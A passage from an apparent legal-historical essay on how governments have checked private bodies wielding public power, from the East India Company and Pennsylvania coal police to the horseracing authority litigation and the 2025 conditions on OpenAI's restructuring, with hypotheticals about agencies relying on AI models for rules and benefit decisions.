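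Muhammad Ali, the nawab of the Carnatic in south-east India, sued the company in the same court in 1791. He had borrowed heavily from the company and its officials to pay for his wars. In 1781 he had assigned it his revenues for the duration of a war with Mysore, but it kept the assignment after the peace. He claimed that it had collected more than he owed and asked for an account. According to Davis (2022), in *Empire in Equity*, the nawab's lawyers argued that the deal was a matter between debtor and creditor, while the company's lawyers argued that it was a treaty between two sovereigns about peace and war, which no domestic court could judge.

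Lord Chancellor Thurlow let the case proceed because nothing yet before him showed that the company was more than an artificial body created by English law. The company then filed a fuller answer, relying on later agreements with the nawab. Thurlow lost his office in a quarrel with Pitt, and in January 1793 his replacements dismissed the suit. They held that the company had dealt with the nawab as if it were an independent state, and that the agreement was "not mercantile in its nature, but political".

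The company's lawyers had also argued that the court should leave such disputes to the Board of Control, which Parliament had created to restrain the company. Parliament didn't act on the nawab's petition of March 1792 either. He died in 1795 with his appeal to the Lords undecided, and in 1801 the company forced his successor to cede the whole Carnatic. Davis argues that the court took a side while claiming to stay out of politics, because its refusal helped the party that already held the land. That seems right, although a ruling for the nawab would have been hard to enforce against a company with its own army.

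Judges in India sometimes went further in limiting the East India Company's powers. Inagaki's *Law, Agency and Emergency in British Imperial Politics* studies two cases from the 1820s in which Indian merchants challenged the company's government in the King's Court at Bombay. In 1826 the court held that it could review the government's acts over property that officers had seized in a war, but the Privy Council, the final court of appeal from India, reversed the ruling in 1830.

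The Supreme Court at Calcutta set the rule in 1861. Workers from the government dockyard at Kidderpore had been carrying a piece of iron funnel along a Calcutta road when their carelessness injured a horse belonging to the Peninsular and Oriental Steam Navigation Company (P&O). P&O sued the Secretary of State, and the court held that he had to pay. Chief Justice Peacock reasoned that the East India Company had never been a sovereign, so the maxim that the king can do no wrong did not protect it. Any private firm could run a dockyard, so a government that ran one had to pay for its workers' negligence as a private firm would. But Peacock added that no one could sue over the use of powers that only a sovereign, or someone to whom a sovereign had delegated them, could lawfully exercise.

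The addition mattered far more than the claim over the horse, because it meant that people could sue the company, and later the Indian government, over ordinary business activities but not over taxing and policing, where they had least choice. In *Nobin Chunder Dey vs The Secretary Of State For India* (1875), a dealer had won an auction for licences to sell drugs and liquor at five shops and paid his deposit, but never received the licences. He sued for damages or at least the return of his deposit. The Calcutta High Court dismissed the suit without deciding whether he was right, because collecting excise was an exercise of sovereign power.

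Sometimes a victim had nobody left to sue. The Law Commission of India's *Liability of the State in Tort* (1956) describes a case in which a police superintendent at Bombay trespassed under a warrant from the governor and his council. Statutes protected the governor and council from suit, and the judge refused to hold the East India Company liable because it had no control over what a governor did.

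The commission thought that Peacock's successors had misread him. In its view, before 1833 people could sue the company for wrongs of either kind, and the only exception was for "acts of state", meaning dealings with foreign rulers such as the nawab. On that reading, the Calcutta dealer should have been able to sue. The Madras High Court had taken the same view in holding that it could hear a merchant's suit to recover customs duty.

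The Supreme Court of India nevertheless followed Peacock in *Kasturilal Ralia Ram Jain vs. The State of Uttar Pradesh* (1964). Police in Meerut had arrested a bullion merchant and locked up his gold, which a head constable then stole. The court found the police grossly negligent but denied the merchant compensation because arrest and seizure are sovereign powers. It applied a rule about a trading company to a claim against a republic, a century after the company lost its powers. The court urged the legislatures to change the law, and later Indian judges have narrowed the ruling.

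American judges also cited the nawab's case. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee asked the US Supreme Court to stop Georgia from seizing their land in breach of federal treaties. The court dismissed the case because it did not regard the Cherokee as a foreign state, but Justice William Johnson relied on the 1793 ruling and called the dispute a "contest for empire". American courts kept citing the 1793 ruling until the 1960s for the idea that judges should leave political questions alone.

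### A veto and a governor's signature

Americans also took public powers back from private firms at home. The Bank of the United States held a twenty-year federal charter from 1816. Private investors owned four-fifths of it, but it kept the federal government's money and could restrain other banks' lending by demanding gold for their notes. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for a new charter in 1832, four years early, because he thought President Andrew Jackson would not risk a veto in an election year. Congress passed the bill, but Jackson vetoed it on 10 July.

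Jackson objected that the bank's charter gave a valuable monopoly to a few rich people, many of them foreigners. The Supreme Court had upheld the bank in 1819, but he insisted that a president must judge the Constitution for himself. He also attacked the clause barring Congress from creating another bank during the charter's term, arguing that one Congress could not sign away the powers of the next. The Senate failed to override his veto, and the charter expired in March 1836.

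Jackson's veto required no court ruling or compensation, but it worked only because the bank's federal charter had an end date. It also left the country without its one check on reckless state banks shortly before the financial panic of 1837, though historians dispute how far the two were connected. The bank obtained a charter from Pennsylvania and operated as a state bank until it failed in 1841.

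Pennsylvania also gave companies police powers. Railways from 1865, and coal and iron companies from 1866, could ask the governor to commission men they chose as police officers. The companies paid and directed these officers, who guarded the mines, broke strikes and evicted strikers from company housing. In February 1929 company police near Pittsburgh beat a miner named John Barcoski to death. The legislature tightened the rules that year, Governor Gifford Pinchot cancelled the commissions in 1931, and a statute abolished the system in 1935.

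Every officer had needed a governor's signature since the 1860s. Any governor before Pinchot could have refused to sign, but no one fully used that power for some sixty-five years. Mine owners had influence in the state capital, and the miners had little until a killing made the newspapers.

### Which tools need a charter?

Forfeiture, the lapse of a monopoly and Jackson's veto work only if the firm holds a grant that the government can revoke or let expire. Cancelling a commission also requires a revocable grant, though a smaller one. Creating the Board of Control required only a legislature willing to pass an Act. A government can use a rescue loan only when a firm is in trouble, and impeachment only when there is an official to accuse. It can also buy out or take over a firm that holds no public grant, but it then pays for a business and not just for the return of its own powers.

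Frontier AI developers hold ordinary certificates of incorporation rather than charters to govern. Watson argues that these certificates matter more than lawyers admit, because states create corporations, give them perpetual life and locked-in capital, and can therefore regulate them. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, still lets its attorney general ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers, a remedy that descends from the Virginia case. The threat is limited because, although revocation would end the company as a legal person, its owners could move the models and staff to a new company elsewhere, much as Biddle's bank moved to Pennsylvania.

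State officials came closest to the old bargains in their 2025 dealings with OpenAI, which they could influence because it happened to have begun as a nonprofit. It was founded in Delaware in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case meant all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state.

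In late 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review on 9 October. In May 2025, after talks with her office and with Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In late October both attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to object to the new plan.

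Under those conditions the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of the state. OpenAI pays for the experts who review such changes, a San Francisco court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

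This resembles the rescue loan of 1773. In both cases, a company wanted something only the government could give, and officials set terms they could not have imposed a year earlier. The power to stop a release also resembles the Board of Control's power, but ministers sat on the Board, while OpenAI's own directors sit on the committee.

The terms have gaps. The memorandum protects the nonprofit's control only while it holds a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can choose to give up. The notice clause gives the attorney general time but no explicit veto, so stopping a change would probably mean going to court under charity law. Delaware requires only two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, so most of the people overseeing the company may also be running it. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen,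 told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control is "illusory" because no one has seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business.

The committee also faces financial pressure not to halt a major release. The nonprofit holds about 26 per cent of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, and Microsoft holds 27 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Halting a release would delay income that OpenAI needs to pay for those services.

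Anthropic, Google and Meta did not start as charities, so no attorney general could have demanded the same of them. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, thinks it a flaw that so much depended on two state officials, whose offices often lack the resources and political will to take on large companies. He proposes a federal charter for frontier developers, with an authority such as Congress reviewing their corporate structure. He mainly wants clear and uniform rules, but the government could also withhold a charter. Parliament's experience suggests that a charter's end date would matter at least as much as its conditions. Because Frazier describes the charter as an alternative to state incorporation, a developer that disliked the terms could presumably decline it.

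The table measures each delay from the event that prompted action to the date the change took effect.

| Tool and user | Trigger | Delay | Who bore the cost | Needs a grant to revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture in court: Crown, 1624 | Colonists' deaths, near-bankruptcy | About 2 years | Virginia Company shareholders | Yes |
| Loan conditions: Parliament, 1773 | East India Company could not pay its bills | 11 months | Treasury, as lender of £1.4 million | No |
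| Supervising board: Parliament, 1784 | New request for relief, reports of abuse | Over a year | East India Company, in lost control | No |
| Impeachment: Commons and Lords, 1788–95 | Hastings's conduct in India | 10 years from his resignation | Hastings, then the company | No |
| Lapse of monopoly: Parliament, 1813 and 1833 | End of a fixed term, rival merchants | Up to 20 years | Indian taxpayers, from 1833 | Yes |
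| Transfer to the Crown: Parliament, 1858 | Revolt of 1857 | 15 months | Indian taxpayers | No |
| Buy-out: British government, 1899 | Risk of war with France | 2 to 3 years | British taxpayers, up to £865,000 | No |
| Veto of renewal: US president, 1832 | Bank's early application | Just over 4 years | Bank's shareholders, perhaps the wider economy | Yes |
| Cancelled commissions: Pennsylvania governor, 1931 | Killing of a miner | Over 2 years | Mining companies | Yes |
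| Charity-law conditions: two attorneys general, 2025 | OpenAI's plan to restructure | Just over a year | OpenAI | No, but needs a charity |

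## The rule that private bodies must be supervised

In the United States, people can use the private nondelegation doctrine to challenge a grant of federal power to a private body. They have to show that the arrangement fails the subordination test because no public agency is in charge of the private body. By contrast, when the nawab of the Carnatic sued the East India Company in 1791, he challenged how it had used its power over his revenues, not its right to hold that power. State constitutions have separate rules on giving public powers to private bodies.

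### Coal prices and telephone charges

In the 1930s Congress tried to steady the coal industry by letting part of it regulate the rest. One statute required smaller producers to follow the minimum wages and maximum hours that the largest producers and the mine workers in a district negotiated. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process. The Congressional Research Service explains that the justices objected to giving the power to private people whose interests often ran against those of others in the same business.

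Congress amended the statute so that regional boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). So a private group with a stake in a binding rule may draft it, as long as a public body decides whether to adopt it.

The rule left open how much the public body must decide for itself. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers to the American telecommunications fund complained that the Federal Communications Commission simply rubber-stamped figures prepared by a private company. The Supreme Court answered that it was enough that the figures "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". The commission's own rules treat the figures as approved if it does nothing for fourteen days.

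The justices also relied on facts that would not be true of every private helper. The commission controls the company's board and budget and can redo the company's work from scratch. The company makes no policy and is "just doing arithmetic". The Court did not say which of these facts are required.

### The racing authority at work

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private corporation that drafts and enforces the rules of thoroughbred racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress modelled the authority's role on that of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Five of the racing authority's nine board members come from outside the industry.

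Owners, breeders, trainers and jockeys must register with the Authority. By registering they agree to cooperate with its investigations, let it search their premises and comply with its subpoenas. The Authority hires another private organisation, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, to handle doping cases. The unit tests horses, investigates, brings charges and decides the cases. Fines can reach $100,000, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents some of the challengers.

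FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's overview of the litigation, describes how to contest a charge. An arbitrator agreed on by the Authority and the unit hears the case. The loser can ask an FTC administrative law judge to review the case afresh, then ask the commissioners, who may decline, and finally go to federal court. The fine or suspension usually stays in force throughout. Liability is strict, so a trainer is responsible for what is in a horse's blood even without proof that he knew about it.

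Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, describes a veterinarian who forgot to clear out his trailer when the Authority banned a substance. Two weeks after the ban took effect, the Authority's investigators searched the trailer and found two buckets of it. The Authority conceded that he had bought the substance long before the ban and had not tried to use it on a horse, but fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for fourteen months. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

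### The 2022 ruling and the repair

Duncan sits on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. That court first ruled on the Authority in November 2022, considering only its rule-making. The Authority wrote the rules and the FTC had sixty days to approve them, but the statute required the FTC to approve any rule that was "consistent" with the Act. It could not reject a rule for being bad policy. When people objected to the Authority's rule on racehorses' shoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the choice. The court held that this put the private body above the public one, and struck the Act down.

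Congress fixed the Act within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The SEC has long had nearly the same power over FINRA. In January 2023 the FTC ratified its earlier approvals of the Authority's rules, and the horsemen, who had won their case, still had to follow them.

The Fifth Circuit and the two other appeals courts that considered the question have since accepted that the amendment worked. The challengers had argued that a bad rule might bind people for months while the FTC was changing it. Duncan answered that the FTC could postpone a rule's starting date while it considered the matter.

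### Who may sue

A person can challenge a private regulator's powers in court before being fined. The Fifth Circuit rejected the Authority's argument that a suit by a group of horsemen's associations was premature because the Authority had not enforced the Act against them. The horsemen had already had to submit to the Authority's rules, including those on searches, and courts do not normally make people break a rule to test whether it is valid. The threat of enforcement was also credible. The lead plaintiff represents some 30,000 members, and by June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

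Gulf Coast Racing, a company that joined the litigation, also claimed that the Act forced Texas officials to run a federal programme. The court dismissed that claim because the company's only alleged injury was that it preferred Texas's safety rules, which is not enough to sue.

A plaintiff who challenges a statute before anyone has applied it usually brings a facial challenge. To win, the plaintiff must show that the law would be invalid in every circumstance. Someone who waits for a penalty can instead bring an as-applied challenge, which requires showing only that the law is invalid in that case.

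### Search first, review later

The Fifth Circuit held the Authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional in 2024. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in June 2025 and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research* (SCOTUSblog, *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, Inc. v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective*). The Fifth Circuit reached the same result on 11 June 2026.

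Duncan concluded that the rule against unsupervised private power must cover enforcement as well as law-making, because opening investigations, searching, fining and suing are all executive functions, and the Constitution gives the executive power to the president. He found that under the Act, the Authority chooses whom to investigate, what to subpoena, where to search, whom to charge and whom to sue. The Act does not require it to ask the FTC first, and the FTC cannot overrule it while enforcement is under way.

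The Authority's best answer was that the FTC can overturn any sanction. Duncan thought this came too late, because the Authority has already carried out its search and imposed its fine by the time an official reviews a case, and an official may never review it. In one case, investigators questioned a woman and, by her account, searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her for four years. She settled, so the FTC's judge never ruled on the case.

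Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that lets a club of car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, which the police department and the mayor can later cancel. Anyone would say the club was enforcing the speed limit. The Act does not give the FTC even that later review when the Authority sues for an injunction.

The comparison with FINRA did not help the Authority either, because the SEC can investigate stockbrokers itself, sue them, take away FINRA's role and remove its board members for cause. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. In Duncan's view, *Consumers' Research* did not change the result, because the telecommunications company's figures have no effect until the agency accepts them, while the Authority's searches and fines take effect at once.

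### The Sixth Circuit's answer

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, the centre of American thoroughbred breeding, upheld the same enforcement powers in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* on 17 December 2025. The judges were considering a facial challenge, so one valid use of the powers was enough to defeat it. They found one in the Authority's ordinary disciplinary cases, because an FTC judge can rehear those cases from the beginning. They added that the FTC could tighten its control by rule, for example by limiting searches or requiring the Authority to ask permission before it brings a case. They left harder questions for a case about a specific use of the powers.

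The US government agrees with the Sixth Circuit. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often with the riding crop. The Authority watches a video of the race and penalises him. The FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation.

The penalty is hard to see as a recommendation, because a recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it, and a jockey whom the Authority suspends cannot ride in the meantime unless an official stays the suspension. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court approved a scheme in which nothing happened without the agency's consent, so the Fifth Circuit's reading fits that case better on this point. The Sixth Circuit has the stronger argument about the kind of challenge, because an FTC judge could stay a particular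 penalty before it began, and it is difficult to say what would be wrong with the Authority's role in that case. Duncan replies that the horsemen object to where Congress put the power, so its proper use in one case does not answer their objection.

The two courts also disagree about whether the FTC can fix the problem itself. Two days after the Sixth Circuit ruled, the FTC approved a rule change proposed by the Authority, which must now get the commissioners' approval before it issues a subpoena or starts a civil action. The Fifth Circuit thinks an agency cannot do this, because Congress divided the work between the two bodies and the FTC may not rewrite the division. Duncan cited a Supreme Court ruling that an agency's own rules do not affect whether Congress's grant was constitutional. Similarly, he accepted Texas's point that the FTC does not approve the Authority's budget, although the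 FTC approved the 2026 budget under its own rule.

On this approach, judges look at what the law permits the agency to do and ignore how closely it actually supervises. The Supreme Court did much the same in *Consumers' Research*, but there the Federal Communications Commission had itself chosen the private company that helped it, so no statute prevented it from controlling the company by rule.

The disagreement also matters outside racing. If a federal law let private auditors keep an AI model off the market before any official had looked at it, the developer would cite the Fifth Circuit's decision to challenge the law, and the auditor would cite the Sixth Circuit's to defend it.

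### What a win is worth

The Fifth Circuit declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional and left the rest of the Act in place. A declaration does not by itself refund anyone's fine, and this one has had no practical effect yet because the court suspended it while the parties asked the Supreme Court for review. In October 2024, the Supreme Court had also stayed an earlier ruling in the horsemen's favour, over Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent, in *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, Inc. v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective* (2024). The Authority still enforces its rules in Texas, but other litigation prevents it from doing so in Louisiana and West Virginia.

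In May 2026, Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. In August, the government and the Authority filed their petitions against the Fifth Circuit's decision. The government asked the Court to take up the Fifth Circuit case and hold Oklahoma's petition until it had decided that case. All the petitions were pending on 8 September 2026, more than five years after the first suits.

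Churchill Downs, the company that runs the Kentucky Derby, got a quicker result from ordinary administrative law, without having to show that the Authority was unconstitutional. It objected to the Authority's fee formula, which depended on each race's prize money and had left the company with a bill of about $2 million. In April 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that the formula was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual standard for unlawful agency action. The Authority now charges by the number of horses that start.

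### Amtrak and the federal officers

Gulf Coast Racing also argued that if the Authority's directors exercise federal power, they are federal officers. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint such officers with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones. The Authority's own nominating committee chooses its directors, so if the argument were right, all of them would hold office unlawfully.

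The other challengers disliked Gulf Coast's argument that the Authority was not really private, because they were arguing that it was too private to hold its powers. The horsemen called the two claims "fundamentally incompatible".

Courts use two cases about Amtrak, the American passenger railway, to decide whether a body is governmental or private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), Amtrak had refused to let the artist Michael Lebron put a political display on a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. The First Amendment protects free speech only against the government, and the statute that set up Amtrak said it was not part of the government. The Supreme Court held that the statute's description did not settle the question. The Court treated Amtrak as governmental because Congress had created it by a special law, for governmental purposes, and had kept permanent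 authority for the government to appoint most of its directors.

Amtrak's status came up again when Congress gave it a part in writing performance standards that freight railways might have to meet. An appeals court in Washington ruled in 2013 that this was an unlawful grant of power to a private company. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2015 because Amtrak was not a private company for this purpose. The president appointed seven of its nine directors, and Congress and the executive supervised its budget and many of its daily operations. The freight railways eventually won on the separate ground that Amtrak had its own interest in the standards.

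Duncan held that the racing authority fails every part of the *Lebron* test. Its founders incorporated it under Delaware law shortly before Congress passed the Act, it began as a private association concerned with problems in the racing industry, and the government appoints none of its directors. The founding date is a weak basis for such an important distinction, because on this reasoning a group that expects Congress to give it power can avoid public appointment of its directors by incorporating a few months early.

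Gulf Coast objected that the government could use the same route to give all executive power to a private corporation. Duncan answered that the private nondelegation doctrine would prevent this because it would require the corporation to work under an agency.

Congress did not create Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, and the government does not appoint most of their directors. If Congress gave one of these companies federal power, its directors would therefore probably not count as federal officers under *Lebron*, and a person bound by the company's decisions would have to rely on the subordination test.

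### Is there one doctrine?

Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023) that courts have invented this doctrine. He says that no single constitutional rule disfavours private delegates, and that the cases usually cited for one apply several different rules. The ordinary nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give anyone who exercises delegated power an "intelligible principle", and he thinks the test is the same for an agency or a company. *Carter Coal* was a due process case about biased decision-makers, who can be public officials too, and the Appointments Clause deals with who may hold office.

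A 1908 Supreme Court decision gives Volokh's view some support. The Court upheld a law that let a private railway association choose the standard height of couplings on freight cars, and it did not treat the association's private status as a special problem. Jackson agreed with much of this view in *Consumers' Research*, writing separately that she doubted whether the doctrine exists independently.

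Nobody joined her opinion. The majority considered separately whether Congress had given the communications commission enough guidance and whether the private company was subordinate to the commission. Clear instructions from Congress would not have answered the second question, because a detailed statute can direct a private enforcer without making any public official responsible for whether it searches a particular barn.

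Duncan's ruling answers Volokh better, though it also supports part of his argument. If the objection to the racing authority's searches is that executive power belongs to the president, the rule comes from Article II of the Constitution. The telecommunications dispute was about law-making, which Article I assigns to Congress. The two halves of the doctrine may therefore have different sources, as Volokh suspects, even if judges use the same words for both.

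The choice matters because each rule leads to a different repair. If the problem is bias, Congress can bar people with a financial interest from the board. If it is lack of supervision, Congress can give an agency the final decision, as it did for the racing rules. If it is the Appointments Clause, the president or a department head would have to appoint the directors. Dropping the private nondelegation doctrine would also reopen the gap that Gulf Coast identified. Judges could close it by applying the Appointments Clause to private people, as a 2007 opinion of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel proposed, but Duncan thought only the Supreme Court could take that step.

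### An agency that does not read

Suppose a federal agency licenses a frontier developer's model and asks it to draft a regulation. Officials publish the draft and sign the final version without reading it. The private nondelegation doctrine would probably not help a business that objected. The regulation has no force until the agency adopts it, and under *Consumers' Research* it doesn't matter how readily the agency approved it. Unlike the telecommunications company's calculations, the draft contains policy, but so did the prices the coal boards proposed.

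Other law does a little more. An agency has to explain its rules and answer serious public comments, and a court can set aside a rule whose explanation makes no sense. Churchill Downs won on that ground. But an agency could ask the same model to write the explanation and answer the comments, and the model would probably do it quite well. A challenger would then have to prove that nobody at the agency had read them. In a 1936 dispute over charges at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the responsible official had to consider the evidence. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that courts should not question officials about how they had reached their decisions.

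If a model decides claims for a disability benefit, how the agency sets up the system could matter a great deal legally, even though it makes very little difference to a claimant whose payments have stopped. In one version, the model drafts the letters and an officer releases 400 of them by pressing a button. Because an official has approved every denial, the arrangement passes on the same reasoning as the telecommunications figures. In the other version, the letters go out automatically and a claimant can appeal to a person. This resembles the racing authority's fines, which take effect first and get a review only if someone asks. The Fifth Circuit would have reason to object, and the Sixth might well accept it.

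The second version raises a further difficulty because it is unclear whether any private body holds the power. A developer that sells software does not decide Mrs Smith's claim, and its staff may never learn that she exists. If the agency writes the criteria, tests the model, keeps it on one fixed version and can switch it off, the developer resembles a calculator maker much more than the racing authority.

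The answer changes if the developer keeps running the model and can alter it. Suppose it installs a new version that applies "unable to work" more strictly, and denials rise by a tenth. People then lose money under a standard that nobody at the agency approved, and a claimant could reasonably argue that the developer had set policy for a public benefit, whether or not it meant to. The agency's control over updates may therefore matter more under the subordination test than the officer's approval. A contract could require the agency to approve each new version, though that approval could be as much a formality as the officer's.

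If the agency controls the model's versions, the claimant may find that no private person exercised any power and no official exercised judgment. The private nondelegation doctrine covers grants to private persons, and a model is not a legal person. To apply the Appointments Clause, judges would have to extend it to software, and the Fifth Circuit declined to extend it even to the directors of a private corporation. The claimant would do better to argue that the benefits statute requires an official to make the decision, or that the procedure was unfair. If she won, the usual remedy would be a new decision by an official, who could consult the same model.

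## Rules against private regulators with a stake in the outcome

A private regulator can answer to a public agency and still profit from its own decisions. In the 1930s, Congress let coal producers set their competitors' wages, and the Supreme Court objected in *Carter Coal* to the producers' stake in the outcome. The due process clauses bar people from deciding cases in which they have money at stake. State regulators who compete with the people they regulate can be sued under antitrust law if the state doesn't supervise their decisions. In Texas, judges weigh eight factors when deciding whether the legislature may hand power to a private body, and one is whether that body has a conflict of interest.

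### A mayor paid by the conviction

In the 1920s the mayor of North College Hill, a village in Ohio, tried alcohol possession cases without a jury. He received $12 in costs for each defendant he convicted and nothing for those he acquitted, which earned him $696 on top of his salary in about seven months. He fined Ed Tumey $100, and Tumey took the case to the Supreme Court.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction despite strong evidence of guilt because the mayor who tried the case received a fee for convicting. The Court held that due process does not allow a judge to have a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in ruling against the defendant. Tumey did not have to prove that the fee had swayed the mayor, only that it would tempt an average person in his place to forget the burden of proof. In 1972 the Court extended the rule to a mayor who kept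 none of the fines but ran a village that depended on them. It also held that an appeal to an unbiased court would not cure the problem, because a defendant is entitled to a neutral judge from the start.

The Court applied the rule to professional regulators in *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973). Alabama's optometry board consisted of optometrists with their own practices. It tried to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for a chain of shops, and such employees made up nearly half the state's optometrists. The Court agreed that the board members could not hear the case, since they stood to gain the chain's customers.

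A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to a private company in *Harper v. Professional Probation Services* (2020). An Alabama town had hired the company to supervise people on probation, who each paid it a monthly fee. The plaintiffs alleged that the company, on its own, lengthened their probation and raised their fines. The court held that, if this was true, the company was acting as a judge with a direct interest in keeping people on probation.

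This rule applies to both public and private decision-makers, so the freight railways could defeat Amtrak's standards even though the Supreme Court had treated Amtrak as governmental.

The rule is much weaker against people who investigate or bring charges. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980) a federal labour office kept the fines it collected from employers of under-age workers. The Supreme Court allowed this because the officials were acting more like prosecutors than judges, no official's salary depended on the fines, and the fines made up less than one per cent of the office's budget. A challenge can also come too early. When a commercial optometrist complained that Texas had reserved most seats on its optometry board for his professional rivals, the Court told him in 1979 that he could object to their bias if they brought a disciplinary case against him.

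*Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) concerned Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Private insurers processed the claims and appointed the officers who heard some of the final appeals. Patients argued that those officers would favour their employers. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The insurers paid claims with government money and recovered their administrative costs, so they gained nothing by denying a claim.

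### Dentists and teeth whiteners

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to keep others out of a market. State governments are exempt when they restrict competition themselves. A private body acting for a state can share the exemption if the restriction follows a policy that the state has clearly stated and the state actively supervises the body's conduct.

The Supreme Court extended the supervision requirement to some official agencies in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The board had six dentists, one hygienist and one consumer (Faegre Drinker, 2015), and the state's other dentists elected the dentists on it. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering beauty salons, kiosks and other non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although the state's dental law did not mention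 whitening. Dentists also sold whitening, at higher prices, and most of their complaints to the board were about competitors' low prices.

The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the board. The Supreme Court held that because a controlling number of the board's members were active in the occupation it regulated, the board needed state supervision, which it lacked. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the board was a state agency, so the exemption should have covered it without further inquiry. He predicted difficulty in deciding what counts as a controlling number or as being active in a market.

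Supervision here requires an official to review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, and to have the power to veto or change it. The official may not also be a competitor. The possibility of review is not enough. In a 1992 case about title insurance, companies jointly proposed rates that took effect unless state officials objected within a fixed period. In two of the states, officials had at most checked the arithmetic, and the Court held that this was not active supervision.

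Under *Consumers' Research*, a federal agency can satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine even if it approves a private body's figures by staying silent for fourteen days. Under antitrust law, however, a state official's silence does not protect a group of competitors from liability. A challenger who suspects that nobody at the agency read the file is therefore much better off bringing an antitrust claim, if she can.

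The antitrust test often won't help someone challenging a private regulator. It concerns power that comes from a state, so it does not directly control a grant from Congress. The plaintiff also has to show that the regulator harmed competition, because losing the antitrust exemption only means that the regulator must defend itself like any other business. The remedies are strong, though. The Federal Trade Commission can order the conduct to stop, and a competitor who proves a violation can usually recover three times its losses. If a state let a board of frontier developers decide which new models were safe to sell, a start-up that the board turned away could use this law if no state official had independently reviewed the decision.

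### The Texas factors

The boll weevil is a beetle that destroys cotton. In 1993 the Texas legislature let cotton growers set up a foundation to eradicate it, subject to a referendum in each growing area. The foundation could charge every grower in the area, including those who had voted no. Some of them sued. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation, Inc. v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court held that the legislature had given a private body too much power. It listed eight questions for judges to ask:

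1. Can a state agency or another branch of government meaningfully review the private body's actions?
2. Do the people affected have adequate representation in its decisions?
3. Does it only make rules, or does it also apply the law to particular individuals?
4. Does it have a financial or other personal interest that may conflict with its public function?
5. Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties?
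6. Is the grant narrow in duration, extent and subject matter?
7. Does it have special qualifications or training for the task?
8. Has the legislature given it sufficient standards to work by?

No single answer decides a case. A concurring opinion objected to the foundation's combination of private management, vague standards and little public supervision, and called the foundation "little more than a posse". An opposing opinion disputed that the foundation was private, which matters because Texas judges are much more lenient towards public bodies. They ask only whether the legislature set reasonable standards for those bodies, as the Texas Attorney General's 2017 advisory opinion *KP-0133* explains.

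According to *Delegations to Private Entities*, a law journal article, the legislature quickly amended the statute so that the eradication programme could continue, and fears that the test would bring down many other bodies were probably overstated. But in 2000 the court used the test to strike down a law that let large landowners near Austin avoid the city's rules by writing their own water-quality plans.

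### How WISeR works

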